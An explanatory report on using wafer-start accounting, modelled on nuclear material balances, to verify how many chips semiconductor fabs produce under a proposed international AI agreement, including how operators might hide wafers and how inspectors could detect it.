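# Wafer-start accounting as a way to verify what a semiconductor fab produces

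## Why would an agreement on AI want to count wafers?

Wafer-start accounting is a way of checking how much a chip factory, or fab, produces. Fabs make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. An accountant compares the number of blank wafers that enter the production line over some period with the total number finished, scrapped or still on the line. If the figures do not match, the records have not accounted for every wafer. Fabs already keep such records for commercial reasons. An international agreement that limits AI chips could use them to check for missing wafers, roughly as nuclear inspectors check a plant's books for missing uranium.

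### Wafers, dies and fabs

Advanced fabs make chips on wafers, which are discs 300 mm across. Machines lay down, pattern and etch layer after layer of material until the wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular circuits called dies. A saw separates the dies, and those that work go into packages and become what most people call chips. The number of dies on a wafer depends mostly on their size. Several hundred phone processors fit, but AI processors use some of the largest dies anyone makes. The die in Nvidia's H100, the chip that many proposals use as their unit of computing power, measures 814 square millimeters, close to the 858 that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure.

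A wafer start is the release of one blank wafer into the production line, and the industry quotes a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month.

Most firms that design AI chips own no fab. They send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies, and few foundries can make the most advanced ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%, and suggests that only two or three plants ran the process behind most AI chips of the time. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines these plants need, and two or three firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The paper acknowledges an exception in China's emerging supply chain, which already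 produces some notable AI chips. A broader count in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) still came to fewer than 20 facilities for all cutting-edge AI chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, so fabs are an obvious place to start monitoring AI hardware.

### What an agreement could limit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let a governing council cap the number of AI chips made in a year, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then withdraw. It would also require tracking every new chip until it is installed in a declared data center, and halt production at any plant where tracking is impossible. Other rules might concern the chips' design. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, imagine inspectors confirming that a fab makes only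 authorized chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors check sample chips, perhaps midway through production, for the control mechanisms an agreement requires.

A wafer count is most directly useful for the cap, which requires a total. It also helps with tracking because it begins before chips have serial numbers. Chips typically get these around testing, after the fab has finished the wafer, so a chip registry starts too late to detect chips from an unrecorded wafer. The count provides almost no information about chip design. A fab that reports the correct number of wafer starts can still print AI dies on wafers declared as phone processors. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are easy to recognize by their large memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, but the memory stacks are joined to the logic die only during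 packaging. An inspector inside the fab would have to rely on the die's size and layout.

A government that wanted chips outside an agreement could cheat more easily at a declared fab than at a secret one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a secret fab for frontier chips as infeasible today because the plant would be so large and complex. A declared fab already has the machines, gases and engineers, and a few hundred extra wafers would look like all the others. The operator could leave them out of the reported starts, or report them and then falsely write them off as scrap or as wafers for testing the machines.

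### What existing proposals say about fabs

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, listed ways a state might get AI chips to secret locations. The first was for an operator to declare its chip-making machines accurately but under-report what they produce. Baker named three ways to catch this: instruments on the machines or their power supply that record production, monitoring the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, and continuously monitoring its perimeter and gates for undeclared shipments. For secret machines inside a declared fab, Baker separately listed inspections for hidden rooms. These examples were meant to show that methods with nuclear precedents could work, not to recommend them. The instruments and purchase records would supply figures for an account of the fab's production, but Baker did not describe such an account.

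Scher and colleagues describe a precedent for monitoring what leaves a fab. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle leaving certain plants if it was large enough to hold a banned missile. Wafers are harder to monitor this way because one person can lift a standard carrier holding 25 of them.

Scher and Thiergart's proposal comes closest to wafer accounting. They propose physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, with inspectors, cameras and interviews, to confirm that a plant has the capacity it claims and makes or distributes nothing unauthorized. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. They note that it "includes inventory audits" but don't specify which inventory, how often or how accurately, and they leave the many details of tracking chip production to future work. Barnett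 and colleagues, including Scher, are a little less optimistic. They rate fab inspections as medium for readiness, meaning that real use would take significant effort, and rate verifying that a fab has shut down as high. That ordering seems right, because satellite images and electricity use can show that a plant has stopped, but someone has to count what a running plant produces.

Another approach is to check finished chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that a verifier could pick AI chips at random and confirm where each one is and who owns it, at every stage from manufacture to disposal. This would work well against theft from a data center, but it would miss chips from wafers the fab never recorded, because inspectors can only sample chips that are on a list. Their whistleblower programs and staff interviews might help, since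 a fab that hides wafers month after month needs accomplices. But Baker and colleagues concede that how well such programs work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most developed of these proposals as a legal text. Monitoring of production would start with fabrication and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Like the others, though, the draft doesn't specify the methods. It leaves them, and even the definition of an AI chip production facility, to an annex that nobody has written.

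Koopmanschap and Barten compared the policies in eight proposals. Six include some tracking of chip production. Three include fab inspections: *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Scher and Thiergart's proposal, and *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The two that cap production most need a reliable production total, but neither includes fab inspections, although the draft agreement leaves room for them in its missing annex. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that production tracking, together with controls on transfers and on fabs, would be technically sufficient for now, because in the worst case governments could halt production at the handful of plants concerned. When they consider how control of fabs might eventually weaken, they discuss covert fabs but not declared fabs that falsify their records.

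Two papers on related questions do not appear to set out what a wafer account would contain, where its boundary would lie or how large a discrepancy should cause concern. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) applies the itemized inventory list from nuclear safeguards to data center hardware. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) does cover the fab, but it focuses on integrity, meaning whether anyone has tampered with a chip between its design and its manufacture.

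### How exact would the count have to be?

The last of those questions yields to arithmetic, at least roughly. Take an invented fab that starts 30,000 product wafers a month, needs three months to finish one and scraps 4% of them on the way. Suppose that it makes AI dies of 800 square millimeters. Engineers estimate the number of whole dies on a round wafer with a standard approximation:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

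Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of one die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 square millimeter die, the formula gives 88.4 minus 23.6, or just under 65. Real wafers lose a few more dies to the unusable rim and the lanes where the saw cuts, so 60 is a reasonable round estimate.

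If the operator hides 1% of starts, that is 300 wafers a month, or twelve carriers. Over a year it comes to 3,600 wafers, which hold 216,000 dies. If half of the dies work, the operator has about 108,000 good ones that appear in no record. Scrap on the line would lower this to about 104,000. The total depends far more on the die yield, the share of dies on a finished wafer that work, and 50% is only an assumption. At 30% the same wafers give 65,000 good dies, and at 80% they give 173,000.

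Good dies still have to be made into finished products. Some AI processors, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, combine two large dies in one package, so the 108,000 dies would make 54,000 of them, each correspondingly more powerful. The dies also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which come from very few suppliers. An evader who gets the wafers out unseen would still have to obtain both.

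One percent is a yardstick for the calculations and doesn't come from any proposal. Whether it is strict or lax depends on what the agreement is for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and hiding output at this rate for a year would add about half a percent to that. By that measure, the leak is tolerable. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has much lower thresholds. It would forbid clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites and prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform that many operations.

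The table below converts clusters of various sizes into wafers from the example fab. It assumes that each wafer yields 30 good dies, that each die is about as fast as an H100, and that doubling the number of chips halves the training time. The last assumption overstates the speed of bigger clusters, which lose some time to communication. The final column gives Scher and colleagues' judgment of how hard it is to find a data center of each size.

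| Chips in the cluster | Wafers needed | Share of a year's starts | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.0003% | 2 years | Challenging |
| 1,000 | 34 | 0.01% | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 334 | 0.09% | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3,334 | 0.9% | 3 hours | Easy |

A single wafer carries enough good dies for nearly two clusters at the permitted limit. Thirty-four wafers, which would fit in two carriers, could supply a cluster that would exceed the training limit in under two weeks, and intelligence agencies might not find the building that housed it. An account that can detect only discrepancies of 1% or more could not enforce such a tight limit. It could help enforce a production cap meant to prevent a stockpile of a hundred thousand chips or more, because it would limit how fast an evader could build one. Other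 methods would have to catch smaller diversions. They might struggle to find even the full 108,000 chips if the owner spread them across at least eleven sites, since each site could then hold fewer than about 10,000 H100s, the level above which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

An exact count of wafers would also be of little use without a good count of dies. The wafers started in a year at the example fab carry 21.6 million dies. An operator who accounts for every wafer but reports a die yield of 50% when the true yield is 51% hides 216,000 good dies, twice as many as by hiding 1% of the wafers. A rule in the draft agreement could help. It treats broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors have overseen their destruction. Inspectors would have to apply the same rule to every die that fails its test at the end of the line.

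## How does a fab keep track of its wafers?

Inspectors who wanted to count wafers would begin with the fab's own records. The example fab has 88,200 product wafers in process at any time, enough to fill more than 3,500 carriers, and each wafer goes through hundreds of steps. That is too much to manage on paper, so fabs rely on a program called a manufacturing execution system (MES). The MES stores the route for every product, selects the next step for each group of wafers (called a "lot") and logs what has happened to it. A lot usually has up to 25 wafers, which share an identifier and a route.

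### From the shipping box to the line

Blank wafers arrive from a silicon supplier in a front-opening shipping box of the kind described in M31, a standard from the trade association SEMI (2008). Each wafer already has an identifier on its back, a small rectangle of dots that a camera can read. SEMI's T7 standard (1997), which is still current, specifies this code for polished 300 mm wafers and is written for dots made one by one with a laser. According to Barcodesoft, which sells software for generating the codes, the rectangle is one millimeter by four and holds an eight-character wafer number, two characters for the supplier and two check characters. Another SEMI standard, M12, covers letters and digits on the front of the wafer. Since the supplier assigns the number on the back, someone outside the fab presumably has a record of it too.

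Before anyone unpacks the wafers, a planner has to create a lot for them. Oracle's manual for Shop Floor Management, a general program for factories that work in lots, describes a procedure that is probably close to what a fab does. The planner enters a product, a quantity and a start or completion date. The new lot is unreleased by default, and releasing it is the wafer start. The planner can reserve the lot for one or more sales orders before or after release. Oracle has a separate type of job for prototypes, tests and rework, which need not end in saleable stock, so a list of lots reserved for customers would not include every start.

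A machine called a sorter then moves the blanks into a FOUP (front-opening unified pod), the carrier they will travel in. The sorter reads each wafer's code, and the MES links the wafer to a lot, a carrier and a numbered slot in the carrier. SEMI (1997) standardized the FOUP's outer dimensions in E47.1, so that carriers from one manufacturer fit machines from another. SEMI now lists that standard as inactive but still valid for use. *Sorter Automatic Operations in A 300mm Fab* (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2002), a paper by TSMC engineers, reports that a full FOUP weighs about 9.5 kg. That is nearly twice the weight of the older carrier for 200 mm wafers, and the engineers gave the risk of injury as one reason to automate the handling.

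A FOUP doesn't always hold exactly one lot, though the two are easy to confuse because both usually hold 25 wafers. Wang and colleagues describe several small lots sharing one FOUP as a basic feature of 300 mm fabs, and a lot can also be temporarily spread over two carriers. An inspector who multiplied the number of FOUPs by 25 would get only the maximum number of wafers they could hold.

### Hundreds of steps

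Once on the line, the lot goes through the same patterning, etching, coating and heating steps repeatedly, with measurements in between. Yang's (2010) thesis, *Design and Implementation of In-Process FOUP Exchange in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which used data from the Taiwanese memory maker Powerchip, describes how software coordinates this. The MES selects the lot's next operation and the recipe, which is the machine's settings. A tool control system passes the recipe to the machine. A third system plans the FOUP's route, vehicles on overhead rails carry the FOUP to its destination, and the MES receives its location. Because a lot keeps returning to the same types of machine, an inspector who finds it at an etcher can't tell from that alone whether it started last week or two months ago.

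The machines also keep track of wafers. Under a standard called E90, which SEMI last revised in November 2025, a machine has to provide information about each wafer inside it, while the factory's software manages that information. 3D InCites' *GEM and GEM300 Adoption* lists a related standard, E87, which covers carriers. Inspectors could therefore compare a machine's log with the MES log. Both belong to the operator, but anyone who falsified one would have to change the other to match.

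Yang divides the machines into two kinds. Some keep the FOUP at a loading port, take out wafers one at a time, and return each when it is done. Others, such as furnaces, empty several FOUPs and process all the wafers together. The furnace in Yang's simulation took four lots at once, or up to 100 wafers if the lots were full. A furnace run often lasts hours, during which the empty FOUPs sit on shelves inside the machine.

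Wafers also change carriers. Some processes leave metal on the wafers and their carrier, so the lot has to move to a carrier reserved for contaminated wafers. After cleaning, it moves back to a clean one. Yang wanted to save time by swapping the empty carrier during the furnace run, so the wafers would leave in a different carrier from the one they arrived in. The carrier's number is therefore a poor way to identify wafers over time, and only the mark on the wafer itself stays the same.

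Between steps, lots wait in automated storage units called stockers. Yang found that lots due for a carrier change could wait there for minutes to hours. In *Data Analytics and Stochastic Modeling in a Semiconductor Fab*, Bagchi, Baseman and colleagues (2009) describe IBM's 300 mm fab in New York State and note that lots always take much longer to finish than the sum of their processing times. If the example fab is similar, most of its 88,200 wafers are waiting at any moment.

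Some wafers wait because their lot is on hold, which means it stops until someone decides what to do with it. Rúben Pereira, a product manager at the software firm Critical Manufacturing, gives an example in a May 2026 Tech Briefs article. Certain steps must follow one another within a time limit, and if a lot misses the limit, the MES can pause it or send it for rework. Wafers on hold are still recorded as in process, so a fab could use a long hold to conceal that wafers had left the building. Inspectors should probably ask to see the oldest holds first.

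Rework means doing a step again. If the printed pattern is out of line, for example, the fab can strip the light-sensitive coating and print the pattern again. Often only some wafers in the lot need this. Bagchi and colleagues say that engineers frequently change the sequence of steps in response to measurements and electrical tests along the way, so two lots of the same product may have quite different histories. Rework and extra steps add machine passes without adding wafers, so a tally from the machines' counters would have to allow for them.

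When the last layer is complete, an electrical test of the circuits on each wafer gives the die yield. According to eSilicon's *System and method for automating integration of semiconductor work in process updates*, a patent from a company that designed chips and paid others to make them, a foundry may do this test itself or ship the wafers to a specialist, and prototype wafers may skip it because the test program isn't ready. The wafer count and the die count can therefore come from different companies, and some wafers may have no die count until after packaging.

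### The transactions that change the count

The fab records each change to a lot as a transaction. The table below lists the transactions from eSilicon's patent and Oracle's manual, and shows how each one affects the number of wafers in process.

| Transaction | What happens | Wafers in process |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A new lot enters the line | Rise by the size of the lot |
| Move | A lot goes from one step to another | No change |
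| Split | Some wafers leave a lot and form a new one | No change |
| Merge | Two or more lots become one | No change |
| Scrap | The fab loses or discards a whole lot | Fall by the size of the lot |
| Partial scrap | The fab loses or discards some wafers in a lot | Fall by the number lost |
| Change of product | A lot gets a new product or route | No change in total, but a change for each product |
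| Bonus | Wafers join a lot, or form one, without an ordinary start | Rise by the number added |
| Completion | A lot finishes its steps in the fab | Fall by the number finished |

A bonus, the least obvious of these, increases the quantity of a lot in eSilicon's scheme. Oracle's version can create a new lot, either from wafers previously written off as scrap or from nothing. Both can have innocent reasons: an engineer may decide that a rejected wafer is usable after all, or a clerk may have entered 23 wafers instead of 24. But Oracle also allows a bonus lot to begin at any step on the main route, so a lot can appear near the end of the line with no history. If an agreement capped wafer starts and ignored bonuses, an operator could add blanks to the line as bonus wafers and truthfully report no extra starts.

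Changes of product matter for an agreement that covers only AI chips. Suppose a fab starts a lot as phone processors and changes it to AI processors a few days later. The total number of wafers started is the same, but a report based on the starts would put them in the wrong category. Such a change is practical only before the machines have printed much of the design, or between products that share their lower layers. Oracle's program can split a lot and change the product of the new part in a single transaction, so anyone reading the log would also need to check splits for product changes.

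Merges can also mix products. In *Multiproduct Lot Merging–Splitting Algorithms for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication*, Bang, Kim and Choi (2012) studied a fab that made many types of wafer for orders with different deadlines. Their method combines lots while their routes and processing conditions match, and separates them when these diverge. In simulations, it reduced delays more than a method used by a real fab. While lots are combined, one lot number may cover wafers of two products, and only the records for each wafer show which is which.

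Oracle's program lets a user correct a lot's record by typing in a new quantity, or by undoing its last move if the factory has enabled that option. Users don't have to give a reason for a split, merge or bonus. These choices are sensible for a business that trusts its own staff, but a verification agreement would need stricter rules. Every correction should be a new entry that leaves the old one visible, and every scrap or bonus should include a reason and the identifiers of the wafers.

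### One lot and its records

According to eSilicon, most manufacturers use a lot number with two parts, a main identifier and a code that changes when the lot splits. In a hypothetical lot of 25 wafers numbered K731.0, the digit after the point is the split code. At a lithography step, a measurement shows that the pattern on ten wafers is misaligned. The fab splits them off as K731.1 for rework, where a robot breaks one. While the other fifteen wait, an inspection finds a deep scratch on one of them. The fab then merges the remaining wafers, which finish together.

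| Entry | Transaction | K731.0 | K731.1 | In process | Scrapped so far | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start 25 wafers | 25 | – | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Move to lithography | 25 | – | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Split off 10 for rework | 15 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Partial scrap, 1 broken | 15 | 9 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Partial scrap, 1 scratched | 14 | 9 | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | Merge K731.1 into K731.0 | 23 | Closed | 23 | 2 | 0 |
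| 7 | Complete 23 wafers | Closed | Closed | 0 | 2 | 23 |

A real log would have hundreds of moves between these entries. In every row, the wafers in process, scrapped and finished add up to the 25 that started. The wafer-level records also identify each wafer. They might show, for example, that wafers 16 to 25 were sent for rework and that the fab scrapped wafers 4 and 22. A sorter should then find exactly those two missing from the final carrier.

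Most of this history disappears if the fab provides only occasional snapshots. Someone who saw the lots after entry 2 and again after entry 6 would find K731.0 with 25 wafers and then with 23. The loss of two would be correct, but nothing would show that K731.1 had ever existed. eSilicon, which applied for the original patent in 2003, complained that the vast majority of its suppliers sent such snapshots because a full history was more expensive to provide. It invented a program that compared successive snapshots and inferred the transactions.

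Several explanations can fit the same snapshots. The program picks the one whose splits and merges involve the most lots, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the least scrap. If lot K731.0 falls from 25 wafers to 15 and a new lot, K731.1, appears with ten, the program would infer a split with no losses. But an operator could have removed ten wafers and put ten others on the line under the new number. The program rejects a split if the new lot is at an earlier step than its supposed parent was, but this check would catch fresh blanks only if the operator reported their step honestly. A customer following an order can reasonably assume the more innocent explanation. Inspectors would want the full log, or at least snapshots that list every wafer's identifier.

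The order of the entries can also mislead. If a lot has lost wafers and moved to a later step since the last snapshot, eSilicon's program can apply a "scrap before move" rule, which records the loss at the earlier step regardless of where it happened. The total is still right, but an analyst who used the records to find which machine broke the wafers, or how far along the line they were, could get the wrong answer.

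### What counts as a wafer start?

So far a start has meant that a particular blank wafer entered the line, but the term often has a different meaning in published figures. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, an analysis of the world's fabs, defines wafer starts as the maximum number of silicon wafers that a fab can process in a month. This is the fab's capacity, whether or not the fab uses it. Semiconductor Digest (2006) used "wafer starts per week" for both capacity and actual starts. Citing an industry statistics program, it reported that the world's chip makers had capacity for about 1.74 million wafer starts a week and actually started about 1.59 million, or 91.2%.

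The OECD also converts its figures into 200 mm (8-inch) wafer equivalents so that it can add up figures from fabs that use different wafer sizes. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so it counts as 2.25 wafers. The next table applies these definitions to the example fab, assuming it runs at 91.2% of capacity, the global figure from 2006.

| Meaning of "wafer starts per month" | Example fab |
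|---|---|
| Product wafers actually started | 30,000 |
| The same in 200 mm equivalents | 67,500 |
| Maximum capacity | About 32,900 |
| Maximum capacity in 200 mm equivalents, as the OECD counts | About 74,000 |
| Product and test wafers actually started | More than 30,000 |

The highest of these figures is almost two and a half times the lowest, though all of them are truthful. The last row has no exact number because fabs also run wafers only to test, condition or fill their machines, and the amount varies. The OECD's definition doesn't specify whether such wafers count. The OECD's data include research and pilot lines, which make up 145 of the 1,433 fabs. Much of the information comes from commercial databases that fill gaps with estimates, and the OECD believes they probably understate China's capacity. The data are useful for comparing countries, but they could not serve as a baseline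 for detecting 300 missing wafers at one fab.

Companies that accept subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 must limit the expansion of their fabs in certain countries, including China. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), defines expansion by the addition of cleanroom or other physical space. The agency reasoned that floor space, unlike wafer starts per month, doesn't ordinarily fluctuate and is much easier to monitor. Companies had pointed out that most plants don't always run at their designed capacity and that output varies from quarter to quarter. Floor space is a sensible measure for limiting expansion but too crude for capping production, since a fab can start more wafers in the same room by running closer to capacity or installing faster machines.

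The NIST regulation *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023) measures most fabs' capacity in wafer starts per year, but it uses stacked wafers per year for fabs that bond whole wafers together. The companies had explained that such a fab completes far fewer stacks than it starts wafers. If the example fab bonded its wafers in pairs, 30,000 starts would yield at most 15,000 stacks, and half the wafers would seem to be missing from the output. None of the ordinary transactions covers this, since even a merge, which joins two lots, leaves the number of wafers unchanged. The records would need another type of entry for two wafers that become one.

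An agreement on AI chips would do best to count physical 300 mm wafers started, including bonuses, and list test wafers separately. It would also have to define when a wafer counts as started, because a lot can exist in the software before it is released, and it can be released before any machine touches the wafers. The example fab starts 30,000 wafers a month, or about 1,000 a day, so a one-day disagreement about when a start happens would shift more than 3% of a month's starts.

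### When the records and the wafers disagree

There is little published evidence about how often a fab's records are wrong. In the clearest statement, Wang and colleagues at TSMC wrote that however careful the operators were, the slots or the total number of wafers in a carrier "are not consistent with" the MES database. As a result, many wafers went through the wrong machine with the wrong recipe. Wang and colleagues blamed manual handling. Sorting and merging took 20% to 30% of the fab's daily labor at the time, and people did much of it by hand.

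The engineers' remedy was to have the sorter read the T7 code on each wafer and compare it with the database. If a wafer doesn't match, the system highlights it on the operator's screen and puts the lot on hold. The check can run automatically or at an operator's request. Wang and colleagues expected automation to eliminate manual errors entirely, which was optimistic, and they listed the handling of abnormal held lots as an unsolved problem. Fabs have automated much more since 2002, so mismatches are probably rarer now. But Pereira still wrote in 2026 that a good MES must ensure accurate records of lot, wafer, carrier and slot, with the sorter scanning wafers to keep the records up to date.

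Neither source gives an error rate. The example fab starts 1,200 full lots a month, so for honest mistakes to add up to 300 wafers, or 1% of starts, one lot in four would have to be a wafer short, with no offsetting errors. That seems very unlikely in a fab that scans its wafers. Putting wafers in the wrong slots is a serious quality problem, but it doesn't change the count. If inspectors found a persistent gap of 1%, clerical error would therefore be a weak explanation.

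Scrap would be a better cover for diverted wafers. Wang and colleagues warned that putting wafers in the wrong machine could corrode it and force the fab to scrap thousands of wafers. One such accident, real or invented, could account for the 3,600 wafers that an operator at the example fab would hide in a year by diverting 1% of starts. The transaction log would look normal, showing a large scrap entry with a plausible reason. Inspectors could test the story only by examining the scrapped wafers, so the fab would have to keep them.

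People in the industry have also suspected fabs of manipulating their starts, for reasons unrelated to arms control. FabTime (2000), a newsletter from a company that sells software to fab managers, printed a letter in which Philip Ong of Intarsia described people who start lots even though the machine the lots need is out of order, because they get credit for activity. The newsletter replied with a story about a fab that measured its performance by wafer starts. A large number of blank wafers eventually turned up above the ceiling tiles, where staff had put them after taking them out of their boxes and counting them as started. FabTime warned that the story was "probably highly exaggerated" and didn't name the fab.

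Whether or not the story is true, an operator could inflate the number of starts this way if a start requires only an entry and an open box. The log would expose the wafers above the ceiling fairly quickly, since they would have a start and then no moves. A cap on AI chips would give an operator the opposite motive, to run wafers without reporting their start. That would be difficult in an automated fab. Yang explains that when a FOUP arrives at a machine, the tool control system checks with the MES whether the lot may run there before the machine gets its instructions. Unless staff bypassed the automation at hundreds of steps, the unreported wafers would have to be in the fab's real database under some number. The operator would then need a second, edited database for the inspectors that matched the logs of every machine the wafers had passed through.

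## What would a balance sheet of wafers look like?

A transaction log follows one lot at a time. To judge a whole fab, inspectors would have to add up the entries for a month or a year and compare the result with the wafers in the building. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carried out its first inspection in 1962, already do this with uranium and plutonium. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) likens the method to financial accounting and stock control, though with "vast differences". It treats accounting as the fundamental safeguard, and seals and cameras as important complements.

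### How the nuclear account works

An account needs a boundary. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the space inside the boundary a "material balance area". It must be possible to determine how much material crosses the boundary in each transfer and, when needed, how much is inside. These figures come from key measurement points, which are the entrances, exits and stores where the material is in a measurable form.

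The account compares two figures for the stock inside. The book inventory is the last physical count, plus everything the records show entering since then, minus everything they show leaving. The physical inventory is what a new count or measurement finds. The difference between them is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of the increases, Y is the sum of the decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a store holds 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. Its book inventory is 110 kg. If the next count is 108 kg, the MUF is 2 kg, an apparent loss. If the count is 111 kg, the MUF is −1 kg, an apparent gain. The ending count becomes the beginning inventory for the next period.

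The significance of a 2 kg MUF depends on the kind of plant. In an item facility, all the material stays in separate, identifiable units, such as the fuel assemblies in most reactors. Inspectors count the units, check their identities and confirm that nobody has tampered with them. MUF should be zero, and the IAEA regards any other result as a problem to investigate, though it may turn out to be an accounting mistake. In a bulk facility, such as an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the material is a liquid, a gas, a powder or many small unlabeled pieces. Operators have to weigh and sample it. Every measurement has some error, and some of the material sticks to pipes and filters, so MUF is almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has taken anything.

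What a bulk account can detect therefore depends on the size of the expected error, which statisticians express as the standard deviation of MUF, or σ. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* derives it from the errors in each part of the balance. With one measuring point each for input, output and inventory, the result is:

σ² ≈ I²(r² + s²) + O²(r² + s²) + (C₀² + C₁²)(r² + s²) − 2C₀C₁s²

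I and O are the total input and output, and C₀ and C₁ are the inventories at the beginning and end. The letter r stands for the random error of a measurement, as a fraction of the amount measured, and s for its systematic error. Both take different values for input, output and inventory. The last term is there because a scale that reads 1% too high does so at both counts. If the inventory hasn't changed, that error cancels out.

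If a plant holds little inventory and its input and output measurements each have a total error of 0.7%, the combined error is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1% of throughput. The IAEA lists the same 1% as the expected error for plutonium reprocessing, along with 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 0.3% for making uranium fuel. Its figures date from the 1970s and reflect operating experience at the time.

### An error larger than a bomb

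At a large plant, a one percent error can amount to a lot of plutonium. Nuclear inspectors compare losses with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a bomb could not be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials* also uses 8 kg per warhead when it equates 10.8 tons with 1,350 warheads. According to SRS Watch (2023), Japan's power companies expect the long-delayed reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate 6.6 tons a year at its design capacity. One percent of that is 66 kg, or more than eight significant quantities. Other estimates put the plant's capacity at 8 tons, which would raise the error to 80 kg.

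*Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a Los Alamos training manual, describes a common rule for deciding when to raise an alarm. The analyst sets limits on either side of zero that should contain 95% of results if nothing is missing. For Rokkasho at 6.6 tons a year, the limits would be about 129 kg either way. A thief who took 129 kg over the year would have an even chance of staying below the limit. Taking a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 5.2%. Narrower limits would catch more thefts but also produce more false alarms.

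Actual results can be better than this. CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that follows nuclear power, reproduced Rokkasho's account for 2007, when the plant was running tests. The plant began the year with 737 kg of plutonium, separated 1,880 kg and ended with 2,612 kg, about 5 kg less than the sum. The account divides the difference among several entries, including waste, nuclear loss and MUF, each under 3 kg. An error of 1% would have been 19 kg. But the account begins at the separation and purification stage, so it leaves out the spent fuel entering the plant, which is much harder to measure. A low MUF in one year is also weak evidence on its own, because a measurement error can hide a loss by chance. CNIC's *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium stocks, adds that a MUF below one significant quantity each year can add up to more than one over several years.

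Experts have long disagreed about how serious this is. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of MIT concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants. The Japanese government replies that inspectors also rely on seals and surveillance. These measures may well work, but if they do, they provide much of the assurance that the account was meant to give.

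Sandia National Laboratories cites work by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech showing that dividing a year into months, or a plant into smaller areas, does not improve the chance of detecting a slow loss and can reduce it. When twelve monthly MUFs are added up, each month's closing inventory cancels against the next month's opening inventory, so the only inventories left in the total are those at the start and end of the year. Testing each month separately is worse, because each test looks for a twelfth of the loss, while the error doesn't shrink by as much. Smaller accounts do show where and when a loss occurred, and they can help catch a sudden one.

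### Are wafers items?

A fab is an item facility as long as its wafers stay whole. Each wafer has its own code on the back, so wafers can be counted without weighing or sampling. The IAEA's definition also requires items to remain unaltered during their stay. Fabrication alters wafers, but a wafer with dozens of printed layers still counts as one wafer and keeps the same code. The exceptions are wafers that break and the few processes that bond two wafers into one.

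Wafers can be counted individually, which is a large advantage over plutonium. The example fab starts 360,000 product wafers a year. If its account had the 1% error of a reprocessing plant, the standard deviation would be 3,600 wafers, the same number an operator would hide by diverting 1% of starts. With the 0.2% error of an enrichment plant, it would still be 720 wafers. With a count of items, inspectors can in principle ask about a single missing wafer and expect an answer.

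Dies fresh from the saw, if they have no serial numbers, are much like fuel pellets, which the IAEA classes as bulk material when nobody identifies them individually. It would make sense to end the wafer account before the saw and start a separate die account there, with the number of dies printed on each wafer as its opening figure.

### The accounts of the example fab

No published proposal appears to describe this kind of account, so the design and figures below are illustrative. The account needs at least five measurement points. At each one, wafers move from one ledger to another or cross the site boundary.

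| Measurement point | Ledger that falls | Ledger that rises | Evidence for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of blanks | None | Blanks | Supplier's delivery note and a scan of the codes |
| Start | Blanks | Product, engineering or non-product | Sorter's scan as the wafers enter a carrier |
| Scrap | Product, engineering or non-product | Scrap store | Scan of the wafer, and the wafer itself |
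| Wafer out | Product or engineering | Finished wafers | Sorter's scan after the last step |
| Shipment | Finished wafers | None | Scan at the gate and the customer's receipt |

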